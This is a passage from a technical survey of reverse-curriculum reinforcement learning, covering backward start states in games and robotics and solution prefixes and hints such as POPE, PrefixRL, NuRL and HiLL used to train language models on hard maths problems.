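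The two groups disagree about whether the schedule should depend on the policy's progress. Salimans and Chen also tried a fixed schedule and found the adaptive one crucial for Montezuma's Revenge. Resnick and colleagues tried advancing the schedule once the policy reached a success threshold, and report that this worked but was too slow. They don't give the threshold, and a high one would explain the slowness. The games also differ, and a 15-minute playthrough of Montezuma's Revenge has both easy stretches and very difficult jumps, so a fixed pace is likely to be too slow for some parts and too fast for others. Resnick and colleagues found that moving too fast does more harm than moving too slowly.

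When there are several demonstrations, each can have its own schedule. Tao, Shukla and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency* on simulated robot tasks, with five demonstrations per task. The table shows how many steps the policy needed before it succeeded almost every time from the start of each demonstration.

| Where episodes started | Steps needed |
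|---|---|
| Random moments in the demonstrations | More than 1,000,000 |
| One schedule for all demonstrations | 415,000 |
| A schedule for each demonstration | 241,000 |
| The same, without shorter time limits for later starts | 335,000 |

A schedule shared across demonstrations moves the starting point earlier only when the average success rate is high enough, even if the policy is ready for an earlier start in one demonstration and stuck in another. Shorter time limits help because an attempt that starts five steps from the goal and goes wrong could otherwise waste hundreds of steps.

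### Letting a guide policy play the opening

All these methods need an environment that can return to a recorded situation. This is easy with an emulator, and for a language model it only means keeping the first part of a text. A physical robot can't put a half-inserted peg and a moving arm back exactly as they were.

One solution is to train in simulation and transfer the result. In *DiscoDemo*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used backward starts from 20 human demonstrations to train policies in a simulator. These policies then generated 3,000 successful trajectories per task, and a second policy learned to imitate them from camera images. On a real robot, the second policy succeeded in 78% of trials, compared with 39% when the training data came from the best alternative source. The method also required a bonus for varied solutions, because backward starts alone tended to produce one fast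 route on which it was hard to recover from mistakes.

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) starts every episode at the ordinary beginning, so it doesn't need to reset the environment to a state partway through a demonstration. A fixed guide policy plays the first h steps, and the policy in training plays the rest. At first h covers almost the whole episode. It shrinks each time the two policies together reach a performance threshold, until the new policy plays alone. The guide can be a policy cloned from demonstrations, a hand-written program or an earlier policy, and it doesn't have to be good at finishing the task.

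The experiments used a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for lifting an object. The guide was a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations, and the reinforcement learning algorithm was QT-Opt, which can learn from stored data. The table gives success rates for picking up any object and for picking up a particular one.

| Method | Any object, 20 demonstrations | Any object, 20,000 demonstrations | Particular object, 20 demonstrations |
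|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 19% | 92% | 5% |
| QT-Opt with demonstrations in its data | 0% | 93% | 29% |
| QT-Opt with a guide, h shrinking | 91% | 95% | 54% |
| QT-Opt with a guide, h random | 89% | 94% | 53% |

With 20 demonstrations, the guide grasped an object in only 19% of attempts, but it brought the arm close enough for the new policy to learn the rest. Cloning alone worked almost as well when there were 20,000 demonstrations.

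Choosing h at random for each episode gave nearly the same final results here, but the order mattered on a longer task in which a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. The guide had learned from 100,000 recorded steps. In one medium-sized maze, the robot scored 87 out of 100 when h shrank gradually, 56 when h was random and 33 without a guide. Similarly, in the *Backplay* experiments, the schedule mattered more in Pommerman than in the mazes.

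A guide can also do harm. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a guide that stands still in a maze, which leaves the new policy with less time and no progress until the guide no longer acts at all. *Backplay* reports sudden drops in the success rate whenever the starting point moves, and *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that changes in h can make a policy forget what it has learned.

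### What the start states must cover

Training from one set of starting points doesn't automatically produce a policy that works from another. Agarwal and colleagues give a condition under which it does. Let d*(s) be the share of time that an optimal policy spends in situation s when it begins at the true start, and let μ(s) be the share of training episodes that begin in s. The distribution mismatch coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

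D = max d*(s) / μ(s)

They prove that gradient ascent gets within ε of the best possible performance from the true start when the policy's parameters are its action probabilities. Their bound on the number of iterations is proportional to D²/ε², and its other factors are polynomial.

On the 20-step cliff, the optimal policy spends 5% of its time at each position (ignoring discounting). If episodes start equally often at every position, D is 1. If only 1% of episodes start at one of the positions, D is at least 5 and the bound is at least 25 times as large. If every episode starts at the beginning, μ is zero everywhere else, so D is infinite and there is no guarantee.

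The starting points therefore have to include every situation that an optimal policy passes through from the true start, but nothing else. The demonstrator's actions don't appear in the formula. With a pass-or-fail reward and no discounting, any policy that always succeeds is optimal, so one successful demonstration is enough in a deterministic game with a fixed start, even if it contains pointless detours.

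If speed also matters, a demonstration with detours may not include the states on the fastest route. Resnick and colleagues describe a maze in which the demonstration leads away from a shortcut, so a policy trained from the usual starting point would probably find the shortcut sooner. In practice, a policy trained from points along the demonstration often finds a shortcut anyway, because it explores around the demonstrated route. With demonstrations ten steps longer than necessary, it still learned the shortest path in 54% of the mazes.

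The theorem doesn't require the start to move during training. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this kind of coverage alone, starting simulated robots in a wide range of situations, from reaching for an object to having almost finished the task. But the theorem assumes exact gradients, while a real learner has to find successes by sampling. If an untrained agent starts at random positions on the 20-step cliff, only about 5% of its attempts succeed, and nearly all of those begin close to the end. Resnick and colleagues estimate that random starting points require N times as many steps, which would mean about 8,000 instead of 400, still far below a million.

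Uchendu and colleagues prove a similar result for their guide. At each step, the guide must reach each situation at least 1/C as often as an optimal policy would, but it can take the wrong actions there. The number of samples needed then grows polynomially with the horizon, even with simple random exploration, which can take exponentially long without a guide.

### Starts that vary

One demonstration doesn't cover enough states if the true start changes from episode to episode. *Backplay* gives the example of an agent that starts at a random leaf of a binary tree and has to reach the root. For half of the leaves, the route shares only the root with the demonstration, so practising along the demonstrated route doesn't help. The sticky-action test poses a similar problem, since each disturbance can take the policy to a state where it has never practised.

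Tao and colleagues therefore added a second phase. After the policy has learned to succeed from the demonstrated starts, it practises on a sample of ordinary ones. Starts from which it sometimes succeeds get the highest priority, followed by those from which it never succeeds and then those it has mastered. At first, the policy succeeds mostly from starts that resemble a demonstrated one, but it gradually learns to succeed from a wider range. With five demonstrations per task, this was the only method in the comparison that had at least some success on every one of the 21 simulated robot tasks. The training data also included the demonstrated actions, so the starting points alone don't fully explain the result.

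Choi, Tao and Christensen (2026) tested how much those actions matter. Their faster version, *FlashRFCL*, runs 1,024 simulations in parallel and averages nearly 100% success on 14 robot tasks within an hour, with one demonstration per task. Removing the demonstrated actions and keeping just the situations lowered performance only slightly.

PPO failed completely in the same setup, and Choi and colleagues conclude that the approach works best with off-policy algorithms, which can reuse old attempts. This is surprising because PPO worked for Salimans and Chen and for Resnick and colleagues. The rule for moving the starting point may partly explain the failure. *FlashRFCL* moves it only when the last ten attempts from the current point have all succeeded. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed in all of ten attempts only 11% of the time, and one at Salimans and Chen's 20% threshold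 would do so about once in ten million tries. Choi and colleagues don't report testing PPO with a more lenient rule.

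## Giving a language model the start of a solution

A language model's state is the text so far, so an engineer can start it partway through a solution by adding the solution's first lines to the prompt. For the AIME problem about pairs of integers, the prefix might be "The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y)". The model then only has to count the pairs, and the checker still compares its final answer with 117.

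A long enough prefix of a solution can let a model often finish a problem it would almost never solve from the start. A model that gets each step of a 50-step derivation right 70% of the time completes it about once in 55 million attempts. It succeeds in 2.8% of attempts when the prompt includes the first 40 steps, and in 49% when it includes the first 48.

The model didn't write the prefix, so the update leaves those tokens out. If the prefix has h tokens, an attempt with advantage A moves the parameters in the direction

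A · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), summed over t > h

Every token in this sum comes from the policy itself, so LUFFY's problem of how to weight unlikely demonstrated tokens doesn't arise.

After training, the model has to solve problems without a prefix. Training on problems whose prompts include a prefix is therefore useful only if it also improves results on problems without one.

### R3 and AdaBack

*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the backward method, previously used in games, to language models. Its method, R3, cuts each worked solution at about five or six places, at line breaks where possible. In the staged version, PPO trained the model to continue from the last cut, then from progressively earlier cuts, and finally from the problem alone. This did only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement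 learning. Test scores dropped sharply when training moved to an earlier cut, perhaps because the model had overfitted to the simple patterns of the previous stage.

Mixing all the starting points throughout training worked better than moving the start back gradually. With Llama2-7B, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points across eight reasoning tasks. Salimans and Chen had found that in Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstration was of little use unless the start moved back gradually. One likely reason for the difference is that Xi and colleagues began with SFT, so their model could already solve some problems without being given part of the solution.

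*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) introduced AdaBack, which sets the prefix length for each problem based on the model's recent rewards on that problem. AdaBack succeeded on an artificial task based on hidden parities (whether a count is odd or even), where SFT, reinforcement learning and the two in sequence all failed. On school and competition maths, a base model trained with AdaBack often did as well as one that had SFT first.

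### POPE

Qu and colleagues developed POPE after entropy bonuses, pass@k objectives and easier problems had all failed to help on their set of hard problems. POPE gives the model one solution prefix per problem and keeps it fixed throughout training.

For each of the 256 problems in that set, Qu and colleagues cut a human-written solution at evenly spaced points and let Qwen3-4B-Instruct continue from each cut. They kept the shortest prefix from which at least one attempt succeeded. If no prefix worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.

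The guided prompt contains the problem and the prefix, along with an instruction to study the partial solution, identify its steps and continue from where it stops. Half of the training prompts are guided, and the other half are the same problems without the prefix or instruction. GRPO trains the model with eight attempts per prompt and the usual pass-or-fail reward.

One of the problems concerns n positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ arranged in a circle. It asks for the smallest λ that the following sum never exceeds:

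Σ aᵢ / √(aᵢ² + aᵢ₊₁² + … + aᵢ₊ₖ²)

The prefix gives a first step, which is to find a lower bound for λ by trying the numbers 1, x, x², … with a small x. It leaves out the value of the sum, which approaches n − k as x shrinks, so the model still has to calculate it and find out whether another choice gives a larger sum.

The table compares POPE with plain reinforcement learning and two forms of SFT. HMMT is a competition that is usually harder than AIME.

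| Training | Hard set, 1 attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Plain, hard problems only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| POPE, hard problems only | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| SFT on prefixes with the model's own completions | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
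| Plain, with 256 easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| POPE, with 256 easy problems | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Plain, with about 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| POPE, with about 1,000 easy problems | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

On hard problems alone, POPE beat plain training by 2 points with one attempt and by almost 10 points with sixteen. The guidance seems to have mainly increased the number of problems the model could sometimes solve.

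The model also improved a great deal with plain training, so it could already solve many of these problems on rare occasions before training. The untrained model's scores support this. If every problem had p = 0.57%, each would have about a 48% chance of failing all 128 attempts used to select it and an 8.7% chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts, close to the measured 7.4%. The experiment therefore shows that prefixes speed up learning on rarely solved problems, but it provides much less evidence about problems with p = 0.

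The gap between POPE and plain training was largest when easy problems were mixed in. With about 1,000 easy problems, plain training reached 2.2% on the hard set, while POPE reached 14.0%. POPE includes each hard problem twice, which raises the share of hard prompts from about a fifth to a third. That larger share can't fully explain the gap, because plain training reached only 8.2% even when half of its prompts were hard.

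### The SFT baselines

SFT did poorly here, while the models trained by Limozin and colleagues did best with SFT followed by GRPO. The training data may explain the difference. Their models learned from tens of thousands of long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, whereas the demonstrations here covered a few hundred problems, and the human solutions were much terser than the model's own reasoning. Qu and colleagues attribute the poor results to memorization when the model made several passes over such solutions, and to a policy that only partly fit them when it made fewer.

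The paper also doesn't make clear what the two SFT rows measure. It describes both baselines as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but an appendix treats reinforcement learning after SFT as a separate experiment. If the rows show SFT alone, comparing them with 13.6% is unfair. The appendix still supports the conclusion. When reinforcement learning started from the model trained on prefixes and its own completions, entropy stayed low and the model solved fewer hard problems than with POPE.

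Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY with the human solutions but couldn't get it to train stably.

### PrefixRL

PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs*, appeared at about the same time as POPE, and Amrith Setlur worked on both. PrefixRL needs no human solutions. The experimenters sample the base model on each hard problem until an attempt succeeds, then use the start of that attempt as a prefix. The title refers to reusing this computation, which would otherwise be wasted (FLOPs are arithmetic operations).

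The main experiments used a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained with SFT to write long solutions. The training set contained 1,000 problems, each still unsolved after 512 attempts. The experimenters then kept sampling until they had a correct solution to each, so the model could solve every problem in the set with enough attempts.

They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. This gave 3,000 problems that each came with the start of a solution, which they mixed with the original 1,000 without prefixes. The prefixes are much longer than POPE's, and many contain the idea that the model usually misses. On five sample problems, accuracy stayed near zero as the prefix grew, then jumped once the prefix included a key step, such as a reference to a useful lemma.

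### What the theory guarantees

PrefixRL maximises the total success rate across problems given with the start of a solution and problems given without one. This objective could in principle favour a policy that finishes solutions well but starts them poorly. The consistency theorem in *Reuse your FLOPs* rules this out for the best possible policy, provided that every stored solution is correct and that the model can represent a policy that produces all of them with probability 1, an assumption called realizability.

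To prove this, suppose there is one bare problem with three guided versions. The highest possible total is 4, and by assumption some policy reaches it. Any policy that maximises the total must therefore score 4, so it must solve the bare problem every time.

Without realizability, the conclusion can fail. Suppose a small model can represent only two policies. Policy A solves each of the four versions 60% of the time. Policy B solves the bare problem 50% of the time and each guided version 90% of the time. B scores higher on the combined objective, 3.2 to 2.4, although A is better at the bare problem. Even with realizability, the theorem describes only the optimum, and training may not reach it.

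A second theorem concerns speed. After T updates with N attempts each, the success rate falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

√(KL(μ‖π₀)/T) + √(log(T|F|/δ)/N)

Here π₀ is the starting model, μ is the policy that reproduces the stored solutions, |F| is the number of candidate critics, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. If the solutions came from sampling the starting model at most R times per problem, the KL term grows only as log R. Raising R from a thousand to a million doubles it, from about 7 to 14.

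The theorem applies to an idealised algorithm that uses a critic and natural policy gradient, starts from prefixes of every length, and takes the next token from the stored solution half the time. In practice, PrefixRL uses REINFORCE with a group average, has three fixed prefixes per problem, and never takes the next token from the stored solution.

*Reuse your FLOPs* also constructs a task on which ordinary reinforcement learning does exponentially worse than a method that can start from partial solutions. The policy has to output a hidden string of H binary digits and earns a reward only if every digit is right. With H = 30, the chance of any success in a million attempts is at most about 0.1%. The task is essentially the blind cliff walk. As in that task, an algorithm that can start from prefixes of the correct string needs a number of attempts that is only polynomial in H.

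The example gives the learner the correct string, so it doesn't show an advantage over SFT, which could copy the string directly. Without being given the string, the learner would need about 2ᴴ random guesses to find it. When prefixes come from the model's own successes, the total number of attempts has to include those spent finding the first success.

### Results with the same amount of computation

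*Reuse your FLOPs* counts the computation used to search for solutions in its comparisons. It gives every method that uses demonstrations the same stored solutions, and measures accuracy on problems presented without the start of a solution. PrefixRL matched the accuracy of the strongest alternative, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, with about half the computation. With equal computation, its accuracy on the training problems was more than 45 points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B. Plain reinforcement learning improved only slowly, even with 64 attempts per problem instead of 8.

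The gains carried over to new problems. With Llama, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025, 12 points above SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025. PrefixRL also beat LUFFY and off-policy reinforcement learning that trained on the stored solutions with importance weights.

SFT sharply reduced the model's entropy, which then fell as low as 0.01 during reinforcement learning. After about 100 updates, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts began to fall. PrefixRL kept most of the original entropy. With the off-policy method, some tokens in the stored solutions had weights of only about 0.001, and the gradients were noisy. A sudden spike in gradient size preceded a collapse in reward.

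PrefixRL's gradients were larger and less noisy than those of plain reinforcement learning. More of its attempts earned a reward, and the guided attempts were shorter because part of the solution was already in the prompt. It generated less than half as many tokens per batch as plain training.

The comparison with SFT is limited because SFT had only one solution for each of 1,000 problems. *Reuse your FLOPs* suggests that a much larger set would reduce the loss of entropy. The results therefore show that prefixes make better use of a small set of solutions, but not that they beat SFT on a large one.

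### Stitching

It isn't obvious why practising on problems that come with the start of a solution should help a model solve problems that don't. If an agent on the cliff walk stored its choices in a table with a separate entry for each position, practising from position 15 onwards would teach it nothing about what to do at position 1.

Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer to stitching. Some intermediate situations are good places to continue from, but the untrained model rarely reaches them and usually fails to finish when it does. Guided practice trains it to finish. Suppose bare attempts reach a good situation 2% of the time and succeed from there 5% of the time, so that p is 0.1%. If guided practice raises the success rate from there to 60%, p rises to 1.2%, and the share of informative groups of eight rises from 0.8% to 9.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the bare problem can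 then reinforce the steps that lead to the good situation.

For this to work, the model must sometimes reach those situations unaided. Qu and colleagues argue that reasoning models make this more likely by backtracking. During a guided attempt, the model often rechecks the given steps or restarts from an earlier point, so it also practises in situations close to the start of the problem, which unguided attempts can reach more easily.

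They tested this by changing the guided prompts to tell the model to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. The model then did better on guided problems but solved fewer of the problems given without a partial solution within 32 attempts.

The inequality problem shows the difference. When solving it without guidance, the model trained with the usual instruction considered making each number much larger than the next, which is the idea behind 1, x, x², …. The model trained with the altered instruction tried setting all the numbers equal and then turned to standard inequalities. This is a single problem, so it only illustrates the argument.

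The test supports the view that revisiting the prefix matters, but possibly for a simpler reason than backtracking. When the model restates the prefix in its own words, the restatement is part of its output and gets a gradient, so a successful attempt makes those early steps more likely. The altered instruction removes this indirect imitation as well as the backtracking.

### Back-generalization

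*Reuse your FLOPs* argues that stitching can't be the full explanation. In one set of experiments, the model trained only on guided problems, which include a solution prefix. Accuracy rose first for prefixes about as long as those in training, then for shorter ones, and eventually for problems with no prefix. The paper calls this back-generalization.

Training with solution prefixes changed how the model begins a problem when it is given no prefix, which suggests that it learned more than how to finish a solution. The experimenters trained the model on prefixes for a single problem and counted how often its answers mentioned certain theorems. At first, about 90% of its answers with a prefix mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which appeared in more than half of the prefixes. This share fell steadily during training, while mentions of a theorem of Dirichlet, initially in fewer than 2% of answers,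 became more common. The openings of its answers without a prefix changed in the same way.

The model moved away from a method that the prefix suggested, so it was not just copying the prefix. The change in its openings also came from updates made elsewhere, which is possible because a neural network uses the same parameters in every situation. However, the evidence is limited to keyword counts on two problems.

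Another experiment replaced the prefix with a complete solution to a different problem. One problem is to find how many games each of 30 teams must play so that all play the same number, given that each team has already played all the others in its division. A related one is to determine when 300 people can add friendships until everyone has exactly k friends. Both involve networks in which every point has the same number of connections.

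The model trained on the sports problem with the solved friendship problem in its prompt. Its success rate within four attempts reached 63% on the sports problem and 60% on the friendship problem, which it had never practised. When it trained without a solved problem in the prompt, it reached only 18% on the sports problem, and the training had little effect on the friendship problem. Training with an unrelated solved geometry problem in the prompt gave a similar result to training with none.

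The model had learned to reach the same answer as the friendship solution in its prompt, but in different words. It did not seem to have memorized that solution, because the probability it assigned to the text hardly changed.

### How far the two explanations differ

The two papers' explanations overlap, despite the criticism of stitching. Both propose that different texts can put a model into similar internal states, and that backtracking brings guided attempts into states close to those of unguided ones. Qu and colleagues also mention that shared parameters spread what the model learns between such states.

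The two accounts differ on how the model gets better at starting a bare problem. In the basic stitching account, the model has to reach a good situation by chance on a bare problem, and the reward then reinforces the steps that led there. In back-generalization, updates from guided attempts change those early steps directly. POPE always trains on bare problems too, so its results can't separate the two effects. The experiments with guided problems alone show that the direct effect exists, but not how much of POPE's gain comes from it. A useful test would be to train only on guided problems with Qu and colleagues' altered instruction and check whether the openings of bare solutions still change.

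*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) shows the model a prefix while it generates an attempt and asks for a complete solution that doesn't copy the reference. It computes the gradient as if the model had written the solution from the problem alone, using importance weights to correct for the difference. This trains the model directly on the prompt it will face later, but it brings back the problem of tiny importance ratios, and the tokens for which the prefix helps most get the least weight.

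### Prefix length as a difficulty control

POPE and PrefixRL both use prefixes chosen before training. As the model improves, it succeeds more often from the same prefix. Once every attempt in a group succeeds, the guided problem no longer provides a training signal.

AdaPrefix-GRPO, which Beliaev published in July 2026, adjusts the prefix length during training so that about half of all attempts succeed. GRPO's updates tend to be largest at that success rate. In a group of eight attempts, four successes and four failures give the update 16 success-failure pairs to contrast, while one success and seven failures give it seven.

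The method first tests several prefix lengths on a sample of problems to find a starting point. Every ten updates, it compares the recent success rate with the target and adjusts a shared prefix length to bring the two closer. For example, suppose the target is 50%, and increasing the prefix from 50% to 55% of the solution raised the success rate from 40% to 44%. At that rate, reaching the target would take another 7.5 percentage points of prefix. The method limits each change to 5 points, so the next prefix would be 60%.

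If every problem had the same prefix length, the average could be 50% even with half of the problems trivial and the other half impossible. Prefixes are therefore up to 15 percentage points longer than the shared length for harder problems and up to 15 points shorter for easier ones. AdaBack adjusts the length separately for each problem, but Beliaev doesn't, because each problem comes up only two or three times in the whole run. In the last fifth of training, all prefixes shrink to zero.

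The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B after training on about 6,800 hard problems. The first column shows results on 1,000 similar problems outside the training set. All methods had the same training budget, not counting the initial measurements.

| Method | New hard problems | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.8% | 57.8% | 6.5% |
| GRPO | 30.1% | 63.7% | 10.1% |
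| SFT, then GRPO | 33.1% | 64.7% | 11.0% |
| Fixed prefixes, as in PrefixRL | 36.2% | 65.4% | 13.7% |
| One prefix length, shrinking on a schedule | 36.8% | 67.4% | 13.5% |
| Adaptive prefixes | 48.2% | 70.1% | 17.2% |

The exact target mattered less than following the model's progress. Targets between 37.5% and 62.5% gave similar results, and even a target of 12.5% reached 41.9% on the new hard problems, well above fixed prefixes. Gradually withdrawing the fixed prefixes at the end of training raised their score to only 38.7%.

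Adaptive prefixes also worked without the final withdrawal, reaching 44.8%. This is further evidence that guided practice carries over to bare problems. But the model still gets some practice on bare problems without the withdrawal, because the method shortens the prefixes as the model improves and removes them entirely from some of the easier problems before the final phase.

The runs were short, with plain GRPO making a single pass through the data, and most variants were run only once. The gain over GRPO also shrank as model size increased, from 22.2 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 9.2 points at 4 billion. It is therefore uncertain how much a large model would benefit.

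Beliaev also reports that the trained model solved about 17% of the problems it had failed in all sixteen attempts before training. Sixteen failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 17% chance of success on each attempt would fail all sixteen about 5% of the time. Beliaev gives no corresponding figure for plain GRPO.

MOER, the hybrid method from Zhong and colleagues, shortens its prefixes on a fixed schedule. In its training runs, attempts that started from a prefix were always more accurate than attempts without one, but the gap steadily narrowed. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has absorbed what the prefixes provided. But the gap would narrow somewhat anyway, because problems with and without a prefix become more alike as the prefixes get shorter.

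### What a prefix can't supply

All these methods need a correct solution to truncate. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) argues that this makes them hard to scale, especially where solutions require expensive annotation. Written solutions are often available for competition maths. PrefixRL can also use another model's solutions, and Llama learned about as well from Qwen's prefixes as from its own. Llama's prefixes were less useful to Qwen, and collecting them took more computation because Llama solved the problems less often.

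Very long prefixes raise the success rate most reliably but leave little to learn. If the prefix for the AIME problem ended with "51 + 67 − 1 =", the model would practise only arithmetic. In the back-generalization experiments, training only on very long prefixes improved performance on bare problems slowly, with measurable gains after 800 updates. When Llama trained on very long prefixes from Qwen, its gains on bare problems were still limited after 800 updates. Beliaev raises a similar concern about the 50% target, since succeeding half the time on the last few lines may teach less than succeeding half the time on a whole solution.

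A prefix also can't help if the model can't continue from it. If a solution begins by citing a theorem the model has never learned, for example, the model won't be able to apply it. POPE finds no workable prefix for such problems, so it uses a random one, which may never lead to a reward. Qu and colleagues suggest that these problems may require training on the solution itself, but they don't resolve how to avoid the memorization and instability they saw when they tried this.

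## Hints that are added in training and withdrawn later

A hint gives the model an idea or a plan, such as "try factoring the left side" for the AIME problem, whereas a prefix would state the factors. The model reads the hint in its prompt and then writes the whole solution, so the update covers every step, including the early ones that a prefix would have supplied.

The drawback is that the model practises on the problem plus the hint but will later see only the problem. *Off-Context GRPO* gives a toy example of how this can go wrong. A model chooses between a shortcut, which always works with the hint and never without it, and a robust approach, which works with probability β either way. If it takes the shortcut with probability θ, its success rates are

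with the hint: θ + (1 − θ)β

without the hint: (1 − θ)β

Training with the hint pushes θ to 1, where the model always fails without the hint. If β is below ½, mixing in an equal number of attempts without the hint doesn't help, because the combined success rate is still highest at θ = 1. The example assumes the model makes the same choice with or without the hint. A real model could learn to take the shortcut only when it sees the hint, which would do less harm but wouldn't help it solve the problem without the hint either.

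### NuRL

*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced NuRL, a method in which the model writes its own hints. Before training, the model receives each problem with the correct answer, explains why the answer is right, and condenses the explanation into a general clue. NuRL therefore needs final answers but no worked solutions.

The model first trains with plain GRPO until the results stop improving. Then it makes eight attempts at each problem, and makes eight new ones only if all eight fail. Seven of the new attempts include the hint. The other doesn't, to make it less likely that the whole group succeeds. GRPO then uses the new group. The table shows average accuracy on six tests, all without hints.

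| Model | GRPO | NuRL, own hints | NuRL, hints from o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.9% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 42.6% | 44.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.3% | 80.1% | 80.7% |

The GRPO runs used 16 attempts per problem, so extra sampling doesn't explain the gains. Qwen may have gained least because it could already solve most of the training problems, which left fewer than 2,000 for the second stage.

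The timing of the hints mattered a great deal. These are the results for Llama on two of the tests:

| Hints | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| On every problem, from the start | 53.4% | 24.8% |
| On every problem, after GRPO | 53.1% | 26.6% |
| Only after eight failures, from the start | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Only after eight failures, after GRPO | 58.0% | 28.3% |

Only the last version beat training without hints.

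Chen and colleagues also argue that NuRL extends the range of problems a model can solve. With 1,024 attempts per problem, NuRL raised the share Llama solved from 86.4% to 94.0% on a test about dates and from 63.6% to 69.7% on GPQA, while plain GRPO brought little or no improvement. But both tests are multiple choice, so a model that varied its guesses more would also score higher. NuRL brought no gain on MATH-500, though the untrained model already solved 96.4% of it.

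### Scaf-GRPO

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes hints more specific only while the model keeps failing. DeepSeek-R1 writes the hints in advance from a reference solution. They give either the concepts needed, a plan, or concrete solution steps, and each of these three kinds has four parts.

The model gets no hints during the first 15% of training, because it can overcome many early failures, such as wrongly formatted answers, by itself. After that, whenever all eight attempts at a problem fail, it tries again with the first part of the concept hint, then with the first two parts, and so on through the plan and the solution steps. It stops at the first success or after twelve extra attempts. A successful attempt replaces one of the eight failures.

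The group is now informative, but in the update the success counts as an answer to the problem with the hint, while the failures count as answers to the problem without it. The unhinted problem therefore has only failures, whose effects mostly cancel on average. Any improvement on it has to carry over from the hinted problem through shared parameters.

Scaf-GRPO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven maths tests from 45.2% to 50.9%, and raised the averages of four other models by 2.7 to 3.9 points. Three quarters of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain came from three small tests. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 30.0% to 43.3%, which is four more problems out of thirty, with one attempt at each. On the 675 problems of OlympiadBench, it gained only 2 points.

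The gain also disappeared when Xia and colleagues compared Scaf-GRPO with GRPO. Scaf-GRPO scored 21.5% against GRPO's 21.9% with one model, and 41.0% against 41.1% with another. Their training problems covered a wide range of difficulty, while Zhang and colleagues had removed the easy ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained on their full dataset, their score fell from 50.9% to 46.2%.

### A second model that learns to hint

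Hints written in advance can't account for the model's current mistakes. HiLL, a method from Xia and colleagues, therefore trains a second model, the hinter, alongside the one solving the problems. When all eight of the solver's attempts at a problem fail, the hinter uses the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution to write four hints. The solver then makes eight attempts with each hint, and GRPO trains it on those made with the best hint.

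The hinter also learns by GRPO, and its reward has two factors. The first is the chance that a hint produces an informative group. The second measures whether the successes would be plausible without the hint. For a successful attempt τ at problem q with hint h, Xia and colleagues define the hint reliance as

ρ(τ) = log π(τ | q + h) − log π(τ | q)

If ρ is the average over successful attempts, p_h the success rate with the hint and p the success rate without it, they prove that

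p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ)

For example, if the hint raises the success rate to 50% and ρ is 4.6, correct solutions are typically about 100 times as likely with the hint, and the model must already succeed without it at least 0.5% of the time. The bound describes the model before the update, so it doesn't guarantee that training will help.

It also implies that the reliance ρ is at least log(p_h/p), so any hint that works well on a problem the model almost never solves alone must have high reliance. The second factor favours weaker hints and problems that the model can nearly solve alone.

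In practice, HiLL divides the reliance by the length of the solution and uses e^(−ρ/0.3) as the second factor. With a reliance of 0.01 per token, this factor is 0.97. But over a 1,000-token solution, the total reliance is 10, and the bound only guarantees that p is at least p_h/22,000.

The table compares HiLL with GRPO and with a version that rewards the hinter only for informative groups. The scores are averages across maths tests taken without hints.

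| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| HiLL without the reliance factor | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Without the reliance factor, reliance climbed steadily during training. With it, reliance stayed low and the hints became shorter and contained less algebra. The method's training steps took 3.8 times as long as GRPO's for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen.

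The reliance factor doesn't always stop the hinter from revealing the answer. One problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. HiLL's hint mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and "a result just above 25", when the answer is exactly 25. A leaked answer directly affects only a few tokens of the solution, so a per-token average may barely reflect it.

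### Reweighting towards the original prompt

Scaf-GRPO and HiLL keep the hint in the prompt when they compute the update for a hinted attempt. *Off-Context GRPO* removes it and corrects for the difference. If μ is the policy that generated the attempt, each token aₜ gets the ratio

wₜ = π(aₜ | problem, solution so far) / μ(aₜ | problem, hint, solution so far)

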